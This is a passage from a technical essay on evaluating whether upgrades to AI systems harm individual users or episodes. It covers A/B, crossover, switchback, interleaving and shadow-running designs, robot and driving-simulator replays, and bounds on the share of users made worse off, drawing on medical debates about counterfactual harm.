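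This margin is so large because it allows for the widest possible variation in the scores. A test that counts losses directly, such as an exact bound on the loss rate, would need less data. A candidate would pass that test with no losses in 99 images per digit. The 36 images here would still have been too few, because a loss rate of up to 8% is consistent with no losses in 36 images.

A candidate that passes the gate can still regress on individual items, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because gains elsewhere in a group can offset the losses. Permitted declines can also add up over releases. Ten upgrades that each lose three points would lower a group's accuracy by 30 points, even if every one passed the gate. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version, as well as with the current one, would detect this cumulative decline.

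## Live users and physical environments

A live episode happens only once. If the baseline gives a customer a refund, the customer can't then ask the candidate for the same refund. Even if the company reversed it, the customer would remember the first conversation and might word the request differently. A robot also changes its surroundings, for example by moving the cup it was meant to pick up. Nobody can repeat the chance events around an episode, such as a phone call that distracts the customer or a patch of sunlight on the robot's table.

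A simulator can repeat the starting conditions exactly. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tests robot policies on simulated household tasks by running each policy twice from the same starting state and with the same random seed, once normally and once with a disturbance. When the runs did not share a seed, the policy's actions were no longer repeatable, even from an identical starting state.

With live users, an evaluator can hold only some of the circumstances fixed. The table lists six common designs.

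| Design | What the versions share | What they don't share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The pool of users and the period | The user, task and moment | One user's version doesn't affect another user |
| Crossover | The user | The task and moment | The first version leaves no lasting effect, or both leave the same one |
| Switchback | The whole system | The time | Effects of the previous version fade within a known time |
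| Interleaving | The user, request and moment | A full output from each version | People choose from a mixed list as they would from separate lists |
| Side-by-side answers | The user, request and moment | What happens after the answer | The preferred answer is also the more useful one when shown alone |
| Shadow running | The user, request and moment | The user's reaction to the candidate | The outcome would be the same whichever output the user saw |

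### A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to the current version or the candidate and compares the groups' average results. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) describes each user as having two potential outcomes, one under each version, of which the company sees only one. Random assignment makes the difference between the groups' averages an unbiased estimate of the average effect. But it doesn't pair outcomes for the same user, so the company can't tell which users the candidate harmed and can only use the averages to limit the share of users harmed to a range.

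Without pairs, small changes take a long time to detect. Suppose 5% of users make a booking and a new version raises that to 5.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 750,000 users in each group. Airbnb finds such numbers hard to reach because its users typically travel only twice a year and may search for several days before they book.

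A company can recover some of the benefit of pairing by comparing users with their own past. If users' earlier activity has correlation r with the result, adjusting for it multiplies the variance by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of users needed by a quarter. Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of adjustment is now common in the industry.

### Crossover trials

In a crossover trial, each user tries both versions in random order. Medical researchers have long used this design to compare treatments for chronic conditions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, point out that a crossover can match the precision of a trial with separate groups using half as many participants, because each person provides two measurements. A positive correlation between the two measurements reduces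 the number further. If they have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance formula for paired differences gives (1 − r)/2 of the participants needed with separate groups, or a quarter when r is 0.5.

The two runs have the same user but usually different tasks. For example, a customer rarely needs to request the same refund twice. The user may also have learned something from the first version that affects the second run, which is a carryover effect.

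Suppose 200 customers try both the baseline and the candidate version of a support assistant. The candidate first asks for the order number and the reason for the refund, so customers who use it learn to include both in their first message, while customers who start with the baseline learn nothing useful. The baseline doesn't ask for these details, but it does much better when it has them.

| Group | First request | Second request |
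|---|---|---|
| 100 customers who start with the baseline | Baseline: 60 succeed | Candidate: 70 succeed |
| 100 customers who start with the candidate | Candidate: 70 succeed | Baseline: 90 succeed |

Among customers using the assistant for the first time, the candidate succeeds 70% of the time and the baseline 60%, so the candidate is ten points better. Over both groups, however, the candidate succeeds 70% of the time and the baseline 75%, which makes the upgrade look like a five-point regression. The baseline's overall rate is higher because it includes customers who had already learned from using the candidate.

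Individual pairs are misleading too. In the second group, at least 20 customers failed with the candidate and then succeeded with the baseline. Their pairs look like outcome regressions, even though some or all of these customers might have failed with the baseline if they had tried it first.

With groups of equal size, the expected result of a crossover is

measured difference = true difference + (L_B − L_C)/2

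where L_B is how much earlier use of the baseline raises the candidate's success rate, and L_C is how much earlier use of the candidate raises the baseline's. Here that gives 10 + (0 − 30)/2 = −5. If customers learned equally useful habits from both versions, the two effects would cancel. General improvement over time, such as customers getting used to the website, cancels in the same way if it raises both versions' success rates equally.

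Medical trials often include a washout period, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. This works for many drugs, but customers who learn a useful habit still have it a week later. Li and colleagues consider a crossover inappropriate when the first treatment changes a participant permanently, as a vaccine does. Learning can also change a participant permanently.

Another remedy is to test for carryover and, if the test finds any, use only the first period. Li and colleagues report that this procedure gives biased estimates. One reason is that the first-period results enter both the test and the estimate, so the test is more likely to find carryover when chance has made the first-period difference too large or too small. An evaluator who expects users to learn should plan an A/B test from the start.

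Users who drop out after trying only one version provide no pair. If users tend to leave after the candidate fails, excluding incomplete pairs hides those failures. In a review of 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments, Li and colleagues found that 62 had missing data, and 52 of those excluded the participants with missing data. Only 19 of the 83 reported a standard error or confidence interval that accounted for the pairing.

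### Switchback experiments

Some systems affect all their users at once. Suppose an AI dispatcher assigns couriers to food orders. In an A/B test, the candidate could look better just by taking the nearest couriers away from the baseline's orders. A switchback experiment avoids this by running one version at a time for the whole city and alternating between the two.

Carryover remains a problem, because after each switch the couriers are still where the previous version sent them. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of this risk to Cochran in 1939. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes systems in which the effect of past conditions fades at a steady percentage rate. With standard designs, the error in these systems shrinks like T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, compared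 with T^(−1/2) if there were no carryover. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as long instead of four. Discarding the data from a suitable burn-in period after each switch brings the rate back almost to T^(−1/2).

The evaluator has to know roughly how long carryover lasts to choose the burn-in. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes estimating this by running a series of switchbacks. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) cautions that switchbacks may be unsuitable if carryover is large or the system is changing rapidly.

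Switchbacks also provide less data than they seem to. A city that switches daily for two weeks and handles 10,000 orders a day records 140,000 orders but assigns a version only 14 times. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) therefore tests significance by reassigning whole stretches of time between the versions. The test is valid if carryover lasts no longer than the evaluator assumed and nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of a switch. A significant result shows that periods went worse under the candidate, but not which orders would have gone better under the baseline.

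### Interleaving

When a system returns a ranked list, one user can see results from both versions at once. Airbnb does this by having its old ranking system (the baseline) and its new one (the candidate) take turns adding homes to a single list. Suppose the baseline ranks homes a, b, c, d, e, the candidate ranks b, c, a, f, g, and a coin toss puts the baseline first.

1. The baseline picks a and the candidate picks b. The two homes form a competing pair.
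2. Both versions now pick c, so it joins the list without counting for either.
3. The baseline picks d. The candidate's next choice, a, is already on the list, so it picks f.

The user sees a, b, c, d, f. Booking f counts as a win for the candidate, and booking d counts as a win for the baseline. Each version is equally likely to go first, so neither benefits on average from having its homes higher on the page. Airbnb then compares the number of users who gave the candidate more wins with the number who gave the baseline more.

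Zhang and colleagues found that interleaving needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. In one test, they deliberately worsened the ranking by moving a random home to the top of the list. The A/B test took weeks to give a conclusive result, while interleaving detected the fall in bookings with one day's data and a fraction of the traffic.

In 29 cases where Airbnb ran both an interleaving test and an A/B test, the results agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.6. Some of the disagreements may be due to noise in the A/B tests. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to choose candidates for A/B tests and still uses A/B tests for the final comparison.

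At least one disagreement had a clearer cause. A candidate version moved some homes up the list to serve a second goal while trying to keep bookings the same. The A/B test, where each user saw only one version's list, found no change in bookings, but interleaving showed a large loss. The regression existed only in the mixed list because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the baseline's homes looked more attractive when they appeared next to the candidate's.

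Interleaving works for search results because users can choose items from the list independently. It doesn't suit an agent that carries out a sequence of actions, since alternating between two agents' actions would produce a mixture of the two, which is effectively a third agent.

### Side-by-side answers

A chatbot company can show a user two versions' answers to the same question and ask which answer is better. The comparison holds the user, question and time fixed and, unlike interleaving, keeps each answer whole. The company should hide which version wrote each answer and randomise their positions.

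The Airbnb case suggests how such a comparison could mislead. A user may choose the slightly more attractive of two answers even though the other would have satisfied them if shown alone. If the user only needed a working refund link and both answers contained one, the preference wouldn't reflect any difference in outcome. A user may also prefer a confident wrong answer, and the company would learn about the mistake only if the user acted on it.

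The conversation can continue from only one of the two answers, so the method compares single turns. To compare whole conversations, the company would need the same user to take part in both, and what the user learned in one would carry over to the other.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, both versions receive each live request, but the user sees only the baseline's output. The company logs the candidate's output for comparison. Hospitals often call this a silent trial or silent deployment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines it as running a tool on current cases without showing its outputs to decision-makers, then comparing those outputs with what happened.

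Silent trials can reveal failures that tests on older data did not. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is caused by a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.) The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

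Shadow running can recover the full pairing when the baseline's output doesn't change the outcome being predicted. For example, whether a kidney is blocked doesn't depend on which model's output a doctor sees, so an evaluator can mark both models right or wrong on every patient and count the regressions directly. But if the baseline warns of an infection and early treatment prevents it, the same warning from the candidate will look like a false alarm.

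Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that a tool is useful. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, argues that the final test of a model is how its use affects patients or the hospital's work. Shadow running can't measure that effect because nobody acts on the model's output.

In a conversation, the evaluator can compare the two versions' replies to the user's latest message, but the user's next message responds only to the baseline's reply. The candidate's first email about a refund might have avoided three more emails or caused a complaint, but neither outcome would be in the log because the user never received that email. An agent running in shadow also can't take real actions, because the customer could then get two refunds.

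Airbnb combines shadow running with an A/B test. Both versions rank the homes for every search, but each user sees results from only one. When a user books a home, the company checks where the other version would have placed it. One of its measures gives the version that ranked the home higher a score of

1 − 0.9^(d − 2)

where d is the difference in position, and differences of two places or fewer score zero. If the user booked a home in third place that the other version ranked tenth, the version shown scores 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

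Zhang and colleagues found that this measure needed about a hundredth of the traffic of an A/B test. Airbnb's main measure, which combines it with a more cautious one, needed about a fifteenth. Across 30 experiments, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with the A/B results, similar to interleaving. This method also avoids the misleading contrasts of a mixed list, because users see one version's complete list.

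The extra precision comes from guessing that a home ranked lower would have been less likely to get a booking, which is not observed. The comparison can also be unfair if one version makes better use of a user's recent clicks, since some of those clicks may be on homes that the other version found.

### Testing on the same users' stored data

A company can also compare two versions on data that users have already produced. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) did this for personalised language models on phones. Each phone stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it has trained on its owner's past choices. When the manufacturer replaces the main model, the old adapter may not work with the new one. Heirloom trains a new adapter to imitate the old personal model's answers on the user's stored inputs, so the phone doesn't need to keep the user's original choices.

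In the main test, the models predicted which of 15 tags a user had given to a film. Each of the 19 users had tagged between 92 and 251 films. For each user, Chen and colleagues trained on three quarters of the films and tested on the rest, then rotated the quarters until they had tested every film. They repeated this for three model upgrades, two from the Qwen family and one from the Phi family.

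The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the old personal model, averaged over users, and the share of the old model's correct answers that became wrong.

| Method after the upgrade | Qwen 1.7B to 2B | Qwen 4B to 4B | Phi 3.5 to Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's general adapter | −15.4 points, 47% lost | −12.1 points, 38% lost | −13.7 points, 38% lost |
| Retraining on the user's own tags | +2.4 points, 21% lost | +2.3 points, 15% lost | +0.1 points, 17% lost |
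| Heirloom | +1.9 points, 14% lost | +0.6 points, 15% lost | −0.3 points, 13% lost |

In the first upgrade, retraining and Heirloom had almost the same accuracy, but retraining lost 50% more of the old model's correct answers than Heirloom did. It also corrected more of the old model's mistakes. This makes sense because Heirloom learns to copy the old model, including some of its errors, while retraining learns from the user's tags.

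Pairing by user also shows how evenly an upgrade affects people. With the general adapter, 18 of the 19 users got worse results after the first upgrade. With Heirloom, 15 got better results and three got worse, although the average gain was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06).

The results for a single user are less certain. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same retraining for the same user and test films, accuracy changed by an average of 2.4 points in one Qwen upgrade and 3.0 in the other. A small decline for one user, such as two points (about two films for a user with 92), may therefore come from chance in training.

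These tests pair users' past inputs, but not their reactions to the new version. The users had already chosen the tags, so the data can't show whether someone would accept a suggested tag, correct it or stop using the feature after too many bad suggestions. Because the films had no usable dates, the test also mixed early and late choices and couldn't check whether users' tastes had changed.

Stored conversations have the same limits as replayed agent episodes, because each message after the first depends on the old version's reply.

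### Resetting a physical scene

Robot researchers try to recreate the start of an episode by putting the objects back where they were. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends overlaying a saved image of the starting scene on the live camera view, or marking positions on the table. It also recommends alternating between the policies being compared in a single session, without telling the scorer which policy is which.

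The starting position can affect success more than the policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Overall, one succeeded 72% of the time and the other 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. Testing one policy mainly from the easy positions and the other mainly from the hard ones would have produced a large false difference.

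Putting the objects back doesn't restore all the test conditions. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. Testing two versions at different times is therefore as risky with robots as with hosted models.

*CLIFT* (2026) tests every version of a humanoid robot's policy on the same fixed layouts, though it notes that real runs can't restart from identical states. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restores layouts from photographs and gives each policy matching random noise for its sampling, but friction and lighting can still vary between runs.

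*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides paired counts from a large experiment of this kind. It compares two ways of choosing where a robot arm's training episodes start. The baseline used random positions, while the Mulligan method concentrated on positions where the robot had failed or that it had not yet tried. For each test, an operator placed the objects using a printed diagram. Each policy ran once per starting position, under an anonymous label that changed at every position.

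| Task | Pairs | Baseline success | Mulligan success | Only Mulligan succeeded | Only the baseline succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a holder | 300 | 34.3% | 46.0% | 78 | 43 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 350 | 40.6% | 51.4% | 80 | 42 |
| Fit a cable into two clips | 300 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 42 | 24 |

The exact McNemar test gives p-values of 0.002, 0.0007 and 0.04, which is good evidence that Mulligan improved the average on each task. These results pool several rounds of training, with a different pair of policies in each.

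The 43 apparent regressions on the pen task, 42% of the baseline's 103 successes, are harder to interpret. A millimetre's difference in placement or a slightly different grip could have changed the outcome in many of them. Two unrelated sets of runs with the same success rates would give about 56 apparent regressions. By the variance formula for flips, pairing reduced the noise by only about 18%, and some of that reduction may come from pooling rounds with different success rates.

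In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators in different laboratories choose their own tasks and scenes instead of using standardised scenes. They compare two policies on each task and scene without knowing which policy is which, and RoboArena combines the results into a ranking. This covers a much wider range of conditions, but each scene provides little evidence about whether a policy has got worse there.

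### Replaying recorded traffic

Developers of self-driving cars can't restage a busy junction, so they often replay a recording of one. The simulated car starts where the real one did, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. This works as long as the simulated car moves much as the real one did. If it slows down earlier than the original driver did, the recorded vehicle behind it doesn't react and can hit it.

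*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replaying recorded traffic caused many collisions when the tested car departed from the recording, while simulated drivers trained to react caused far fewer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects assessments of driving systems in *AETHER*. They built three-dimensional scenes from real recordings and ran four driving systems in them. Each of 656 pairs of runs used the same system and the same start, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their way.

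The table shows the number of episodes with each kind of collision. A collision counts as the tested car's fault unless the car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Driving system | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, reactive traffic | Not at fault, replayed traffic | Not at fault, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
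| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All four | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed almost all the collisions that were not the tested car's fault. Under replay, 98% of those collisions were from behind, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. The increase in at-fault collisions from 113 to 139 was not statistically significant.

An evaluator who ignored fault could draw the wrong conclusion about an upgrade. When the two kinds of collision are added together, VAD has the lowest total of the four systems with replayed traffic (70) and the highest with reactive traffic (46). Its lead over the next-best system with replayed traffic is small enough to be due to chance. On a broader driving score, the four systems ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, though systems next to each other in the ranking had scores too close to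 tell apart.

Replay can also favour the baseline. If the baseline was driving when the recording was made, the other vehicles were reacting to its choices, but they will not react to a candidate that drives differently. Running both versions with the same reactive traffic is fairer, but the result then depends on how realistic that traffic is. Li and colleagues have not tested their reactive traffic against real driving. When they replaced it with a few vehicles that followed simple rules, the collision outcome changed in about half the episodes, although the number of vehicles changed as well as their behaviour.

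The car's simulated view also gets less reliable as the car leaves the recorded path, because the simulator must fill in what the original cameras didn't record. Li and colleagues therefore mark a moment as trusted only if the car is within two or three metres of that path, depending on the driving system, and pointing within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments. The other 36% might be due to errors in the simulated view, so an evaluator shouldn't count them as regressions without further checks.

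## Which claims about individual episodes cannot be tested

Each user in an A/B test gets only one version, and each user in a crossover trial gets the second version only after the first. Even unlimited data of this kind can't show the exact share of episodes in which the candidate fails but the baseline would have succeeded. The data can only limit that share to a range, which is sometimes narrow enough to act on.

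### What two success rates reveal

Suppose the baseline succeeds for 80% of users and the candidate for 85%. Let w be the share of users made worse off, meaning those for whom the baseline would succeed and the candidate would fail. Given the two success rates, w is the only remaining unknown.

| | Candidate would succeed | Candidate would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline would succeed | 80% − w | w | 80% |
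| Baseline would fail | 5% + w | 15% − w | 20% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

None of these shares can be negative, so w lies between 0 and 15%, and every value in that range fits the data equally well. If the baseline succeeds with probability p and the candidate with probability q, the limits are

max(0, p − q) ≤ w ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. If the two outcomes were independent, w would be 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%. But independence is an assumption. Some requests are hard for both versions, which would make w smaller. If the versions had opposite strengths, w would be larger.

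The lower limit on the share of users who are worse off is above zero only if the average success rate falls. If success had dropped from 85% to 80%, at least 5% of users would be worse off. When the average rises, the two rates alone can't show that anyone was harmed.

Overall success rates can be consistent with a wide range of per-episode regressions. In Fan and colleagues' household episodes, the success rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, which could happen with anywhere from 0 to 41.6% of episodes getting worse. They counted 11.9%, a figure that depends on pairing the runs by seed.

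### Narrower limits from user features

Information about users can narrow the range. Kallus proves that the tightest possible limits come from applying the Fréchet bounds separately to each group of users with the same known features and averaging the results. This requires assigning versions at random among users with the same features, as in an A/B test.

Suppose three quarters of the users in the example have personal accounts and the rest have business accounts.

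| Accounts | Share of users | Baseline succeeds | Candidate succeeds | Worse off within the group | Worse off, as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 75% | 100% | 95% | exactly 5% | 3.75% |
| Business | 25% | 20% | 55% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 5% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 85% | | 3.75% to 8.75% |

The overall success rates are the same as before, but the range has narrowed from 0–15% to 3.75–8.75%. The company now knows that the upgrade harms some users even though the average rises.

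A quantity is identified if unlimited data from a given design would determine it exactly. Kallus proves that the share made worse off is identified only if, for almost every combination of features, at least one of the versions always succeeds or always fails. Personal accounts meet this condition because the baseline always succeeds on them, so every failure under the candidate is a regression. Business accounts don't meet it, so adding more users of the same kind would not identify the share made worse off.

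The lower limit on the share of users made worse off comes only from groups whose average falls. Here the personal accounts lose five points and make up 75% of users, so the limit is 3.75%. The company could keep the baseline for them and move only the business accounts to the candidate. Success would then rise to 88.75%, and between 0 and 5% of users would be worse off than before. Kallus shows that when every group gets the version with the better average for that group, the data can never prove that anyone got the wrong version, though they usually can't rule it out.

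The same calculation works for a benchmark if each item counts as a group. The lower limit is then the total fall in pass probability on the items that got worse, divided by the number of items, so it measures the probability regressions. The upper limit also includes failures due to chance. For the unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.7, the limits are 0 and 30%, which match the lowest and highest rates that different ways of sharing draws produced. If image classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, every item meets Kallus's condition, so the count of negative flips is exact.

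In practice, an evaluator has to estimate success rates for many combinations of features, and Kallus's method uses machine learning to do this. If the chance of getting each version is known, as it is in an A/B test, poor predictions make the estimated range wider than necessary, but with enough data the range still contains the true share. In a simulation, the limits narrowed from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the features became more predictive.

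Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The data were consistent with no one being harmed by the move until personal features were included. The lower limit on the share harmed was then above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work only under the private programme. The features were not very informative, and the range of possible shares remained wide.

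### Would the old version have avoided this failure?

An investigator often starts from a failure that has already happened. If the candidate failed in an episode, the chance that the baseline would have succeeded is w/(1 − q), where 1 − q is the candidate's failure rate. Watson and Beckers (2026) call this kind of probability the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Their example is the chance that a smoker with cancer would not have had it without smoking.

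| What the investigator knows about the episode | Baseline's success rate | Candidate's success rate | Chance that the baseline would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rates | 80% | 85% | 0 to 100% |
| It involved a business account | 20% | 55% | 0 to 44% |
| It involved a personal account | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| It was an item that got much worse | 95% | 60% | 87.5% to 100% |

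Overall success rates can't show whether the new version caused a particular failure, but a large fall in the success rate on the same task can come close to showing that it did. When an investigator can't replay the original episode, running both versions many times on that task may therefore provide the best available evidence.

### Learning from what users choose

Data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the range further. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example of a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients of each sex survive with the drug and 21% without it. In a survey of people who choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among the men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it. Among the women, the figures are 27% and 70%.

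The table combines the trial and the survey, per 100 patients of each sex, with figures rounded.

| | The 70 who would choose the drug | The 30 who would avoid it | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who survive with the drug | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Men who survive without it | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Women who survive with the drug | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Women who survive without it | 0 | 21 | 21 |

In the survey, 70 of every 100 men took the drug and 70% of them survived, which is 49 men. The trial shows that only 49 men in 100 would survive if all of them took the drug, so the 30 who would avoid it would all die if they took it. The other zeros follow in the same way. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21, while it saves 28 women in 100 and kills none. This difference could not have been found from the trial alone.

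A company could collect similar data by letting some users choose between two versions and assigning versions to others at random. Both sets of users must come from the same population, and a version must work equally well for a given user whether they chose it or were assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that the second condition often fails in medicine, because taking part in a study can affect how patients respond.

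Real data would rarely give such exact answers. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that every man in the example who wanted the drug would have died without it, and every man who avoided it would have died with it. This is Kallus's condition again, with the patient's choice as the feature.

### Graded scores and stochastic dominance

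With graded scores, enough separate runs of each version can show that the candidate's score distribution stochastically dominates the baseline's. By Strassen's theorem, the episodes could then be matched so that none gets worse, but some may still get worse under the actual matching.

Suppose the baseline scores 1, 2 or 3 points with equal probability, and the candidate scores 2, 3 or 4. The candidate's distribution dominates the baseline's. The table shows two ways the episodes could be paired.

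| Baseline's score | Candidate's score, first matching | Candidate's score, second matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

Both matchings give the same two distributions and the same average gain of one point, but no episode gets worse under the first matching, while a third of the episodes get worse under the second.

The limits for graded scores are called Makarov bounds, and Kallus gives a version that also covers tied scores. The upper limit follows from a short argument. Choose any score y. If the baseline scores at most y and the candidate at least y, the candidate has not done worse. The chance of this is at least P(B ≤ y) − P(C < y), so

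P(C < B) ≤ 1 − P(B ≤ y) + P(C < y)

The evaluator uses the y that gives the smallest result. In the example, y = 2 gives 1 − 2/3 + 0 = 1/3, so no matching can involve more harm than the second one in the table.

With more possible scores, dominance rules out even less. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to score any whole number from 1 to 100, and the candidate any from 2 to 101. The candidate's distribution still dominates, but the candidate could score lower than the baseline in 98% of episodes. This happens if it scores one point lower whenever the baseline scores 3 or more, and 99 points higher whenever the baseline scores 1 or 2. A count of regressions doesn't distinguish a loss of one point from a loss of 99, so an evaluator who uses graded scores should also report how large the losses are.

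### What a simulator's count means

In a simulator, an evaluator can run both versions on the same episode and count the regressions directly. The count is exact, but it depends on how the program assigns random numbers. The table shows three simulators of the upgrade from 80% to 85%, where u and v are separate random draws between 0 and 1.

| Simulator | Baseline succeeds when | Candidate succeeds when | Episodes that get worse |
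|---|---|---|---|
| First | u is below 0.80 | u is below 0.85 | 0% |
| Second | u is below 0.80 | v is below 0.85 | 12% |
| Third | u is below 0.80 | u is above 0.15 | 15% |

All three programs reproduce the two success rates. If each real episode used only one version, records of those episodes could not show which program is right. All three could also pass the placebo check for misaligned draws, because each program does what its designer intended.

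The choice of identifiers can determine whether an individual patient can be compared across runs. Buffalo and colleagues argue that if the random draw for a patient's infection is keyed to the health worker, and the worker changes between runs, then no valid comparison exists for that patient and only averages over many patients make sense.

When two language models share noise, Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe one model's run as the factual world and the other's as a counterfactual world in which only the model has changed. This description is reasonable once the evaluator has fixed a sampler, but the number of regressions still depends on the sampler chosen, except in special cases such as two-answer questions with stable samplers. Even when a test finds no losses in n pairs, the resulting limit of about 3/n on the loss rate applies only to the coupling used in that test.

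An evaluator can sometimes replace an assumption about shared luck with a measurement. Suppose refunds fail mainly because of outages at the bank, which would affect both versions. If the evaluator records the outages, they become a known feature of each episode, which narrows the limits on w. Without a measurable cause, repeating the simulation only makes the count more precise under the coupling the designer chose.

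### Should individual harm guide decisions?

Researchers in medical statistics disagree about whether such harm should influence decisions. Mueller and Pearl argue that it should, using the example of a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on deaths, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and a rule based on averages treats these two cases the same. If the drug also relieves pain, they argue, everyone would accept it in the first case, but patients whose pain is bearable would avoid it in the second.

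However, a patient who can't tell which group they belong to has a 10% risk of death in both cases, with or without the drug. The distinction matters for that patient's decision only if they have evidence about how they would respond, or if they think being killed by a treatment is worse than dying for lack of one.

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) compares two definitions of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than the same patient would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when patients with the same known features do worse on average with the treatment than without it. Experiments can measure interventionist harm. For an upgrade to an AI system, counterfactual harm is an outcome regression, and interventionist harm is a fall in the success rate among episodes with the same known features.

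Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and raise several problems with using counterfactual harm. Patients almost never learn whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can check directly whether a policy worked. When the data give only a range for this harm, decision-makers also need another rule, such as minimising the worst possible regret, and different rules can lead to different decisions however much data they have. Most seriously, a policy that avoids counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than one that minimises deaths.

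Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), show that both positions fit one rule. The rule, as Watson and Beckers write it, is to adopt a treatment if

share who benefit > (1 + λ) × share harmed

where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary rule of choosing the better average. Since the share who benefit minus the share harmed equals the average gain, a positive λ requires the share harmed to be less than the average gain divided by λ.

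Suppose a company sets λ at 2, so that the users who benefit must outnumber those harmed by more than three to one. For the upgrade from 80% to 85%, the share harmed must then be below 2.5%. The overall rates are not enough to decide, because they are consistent with any share from 0 to 15%. The figures by account type show that the share is at least 3.75%, so under this rule the company would not upgrade everyone. Keeping the old version for everyone would mean succeeding with 80 users in 100 instead of 85, the kind of loss Sarvet and Stensrud warn about. Upgrading only the business accounts avoids the known harm to personal accounts and succeeds with more users than giving everyone either version.

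Watson and Beckers respond to the complaint that counterfactual harm is usually unknown by pointing out that a decision needs only a limit on the right side of the threshold. Their example combines the same trial results of 49% and 21% with an invented, less extreme survey. With λ = 2, the drug is acceptable if it harms fewer than 14% of patients. The trial alone limits harm to 21%, and adding the survey lowers the limit to 16%. If they also assume that the drug never lowers any patient's chance of recovery, the limit falls to 11.5%, and the drug is acceptable.

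That assumption would be hard to defend for many AI upgrades, because it means no item has a probability regression. In every upgrade and benchmark they tested, Xu and Wu found questions on which the new model did reliably worse than the old one.

Watson and Beckers also show that the usual count of harm includes ordinary bad luck. In their models, some outcomes remain random even when every cause is known. If a patient recovers with probability c whether or not they receive a useless treatment, the probability that they recover without it but not with it is c(1 − c). For c = 0.7, this is 21%, the same share of apparent regressions that separate runs give for an unchanged item. They suggest using this level as a guide when choosing λ, since a value that assumes no randomness would be too strict.

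Supporters of the counterfactual view also argue that averages can miss harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that any definition based only on what actually happens will miss harmful actions in some situations. Mueller and Pearl's example of the men seems to support this, because the drug raises men's average survival but kills 21 in 100 of them.

Sarvet and Stensrud's 2024 rejoinder answers that example. Among men who would avoid the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it, so the average within that group shows the harm. They prove that in Mueller and Pearl's setting, whenever a trial combined with a survey proves that some patients are harmed, either those who would choose the treatment or those who would avoid it do worse on average with it. Kallus's lower limit has the same property for groups defined by user features. The proof covers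 only choices between two options with outcomes that are either good or bad, so it doesn't settle the broader claim by Richens and colleagues.

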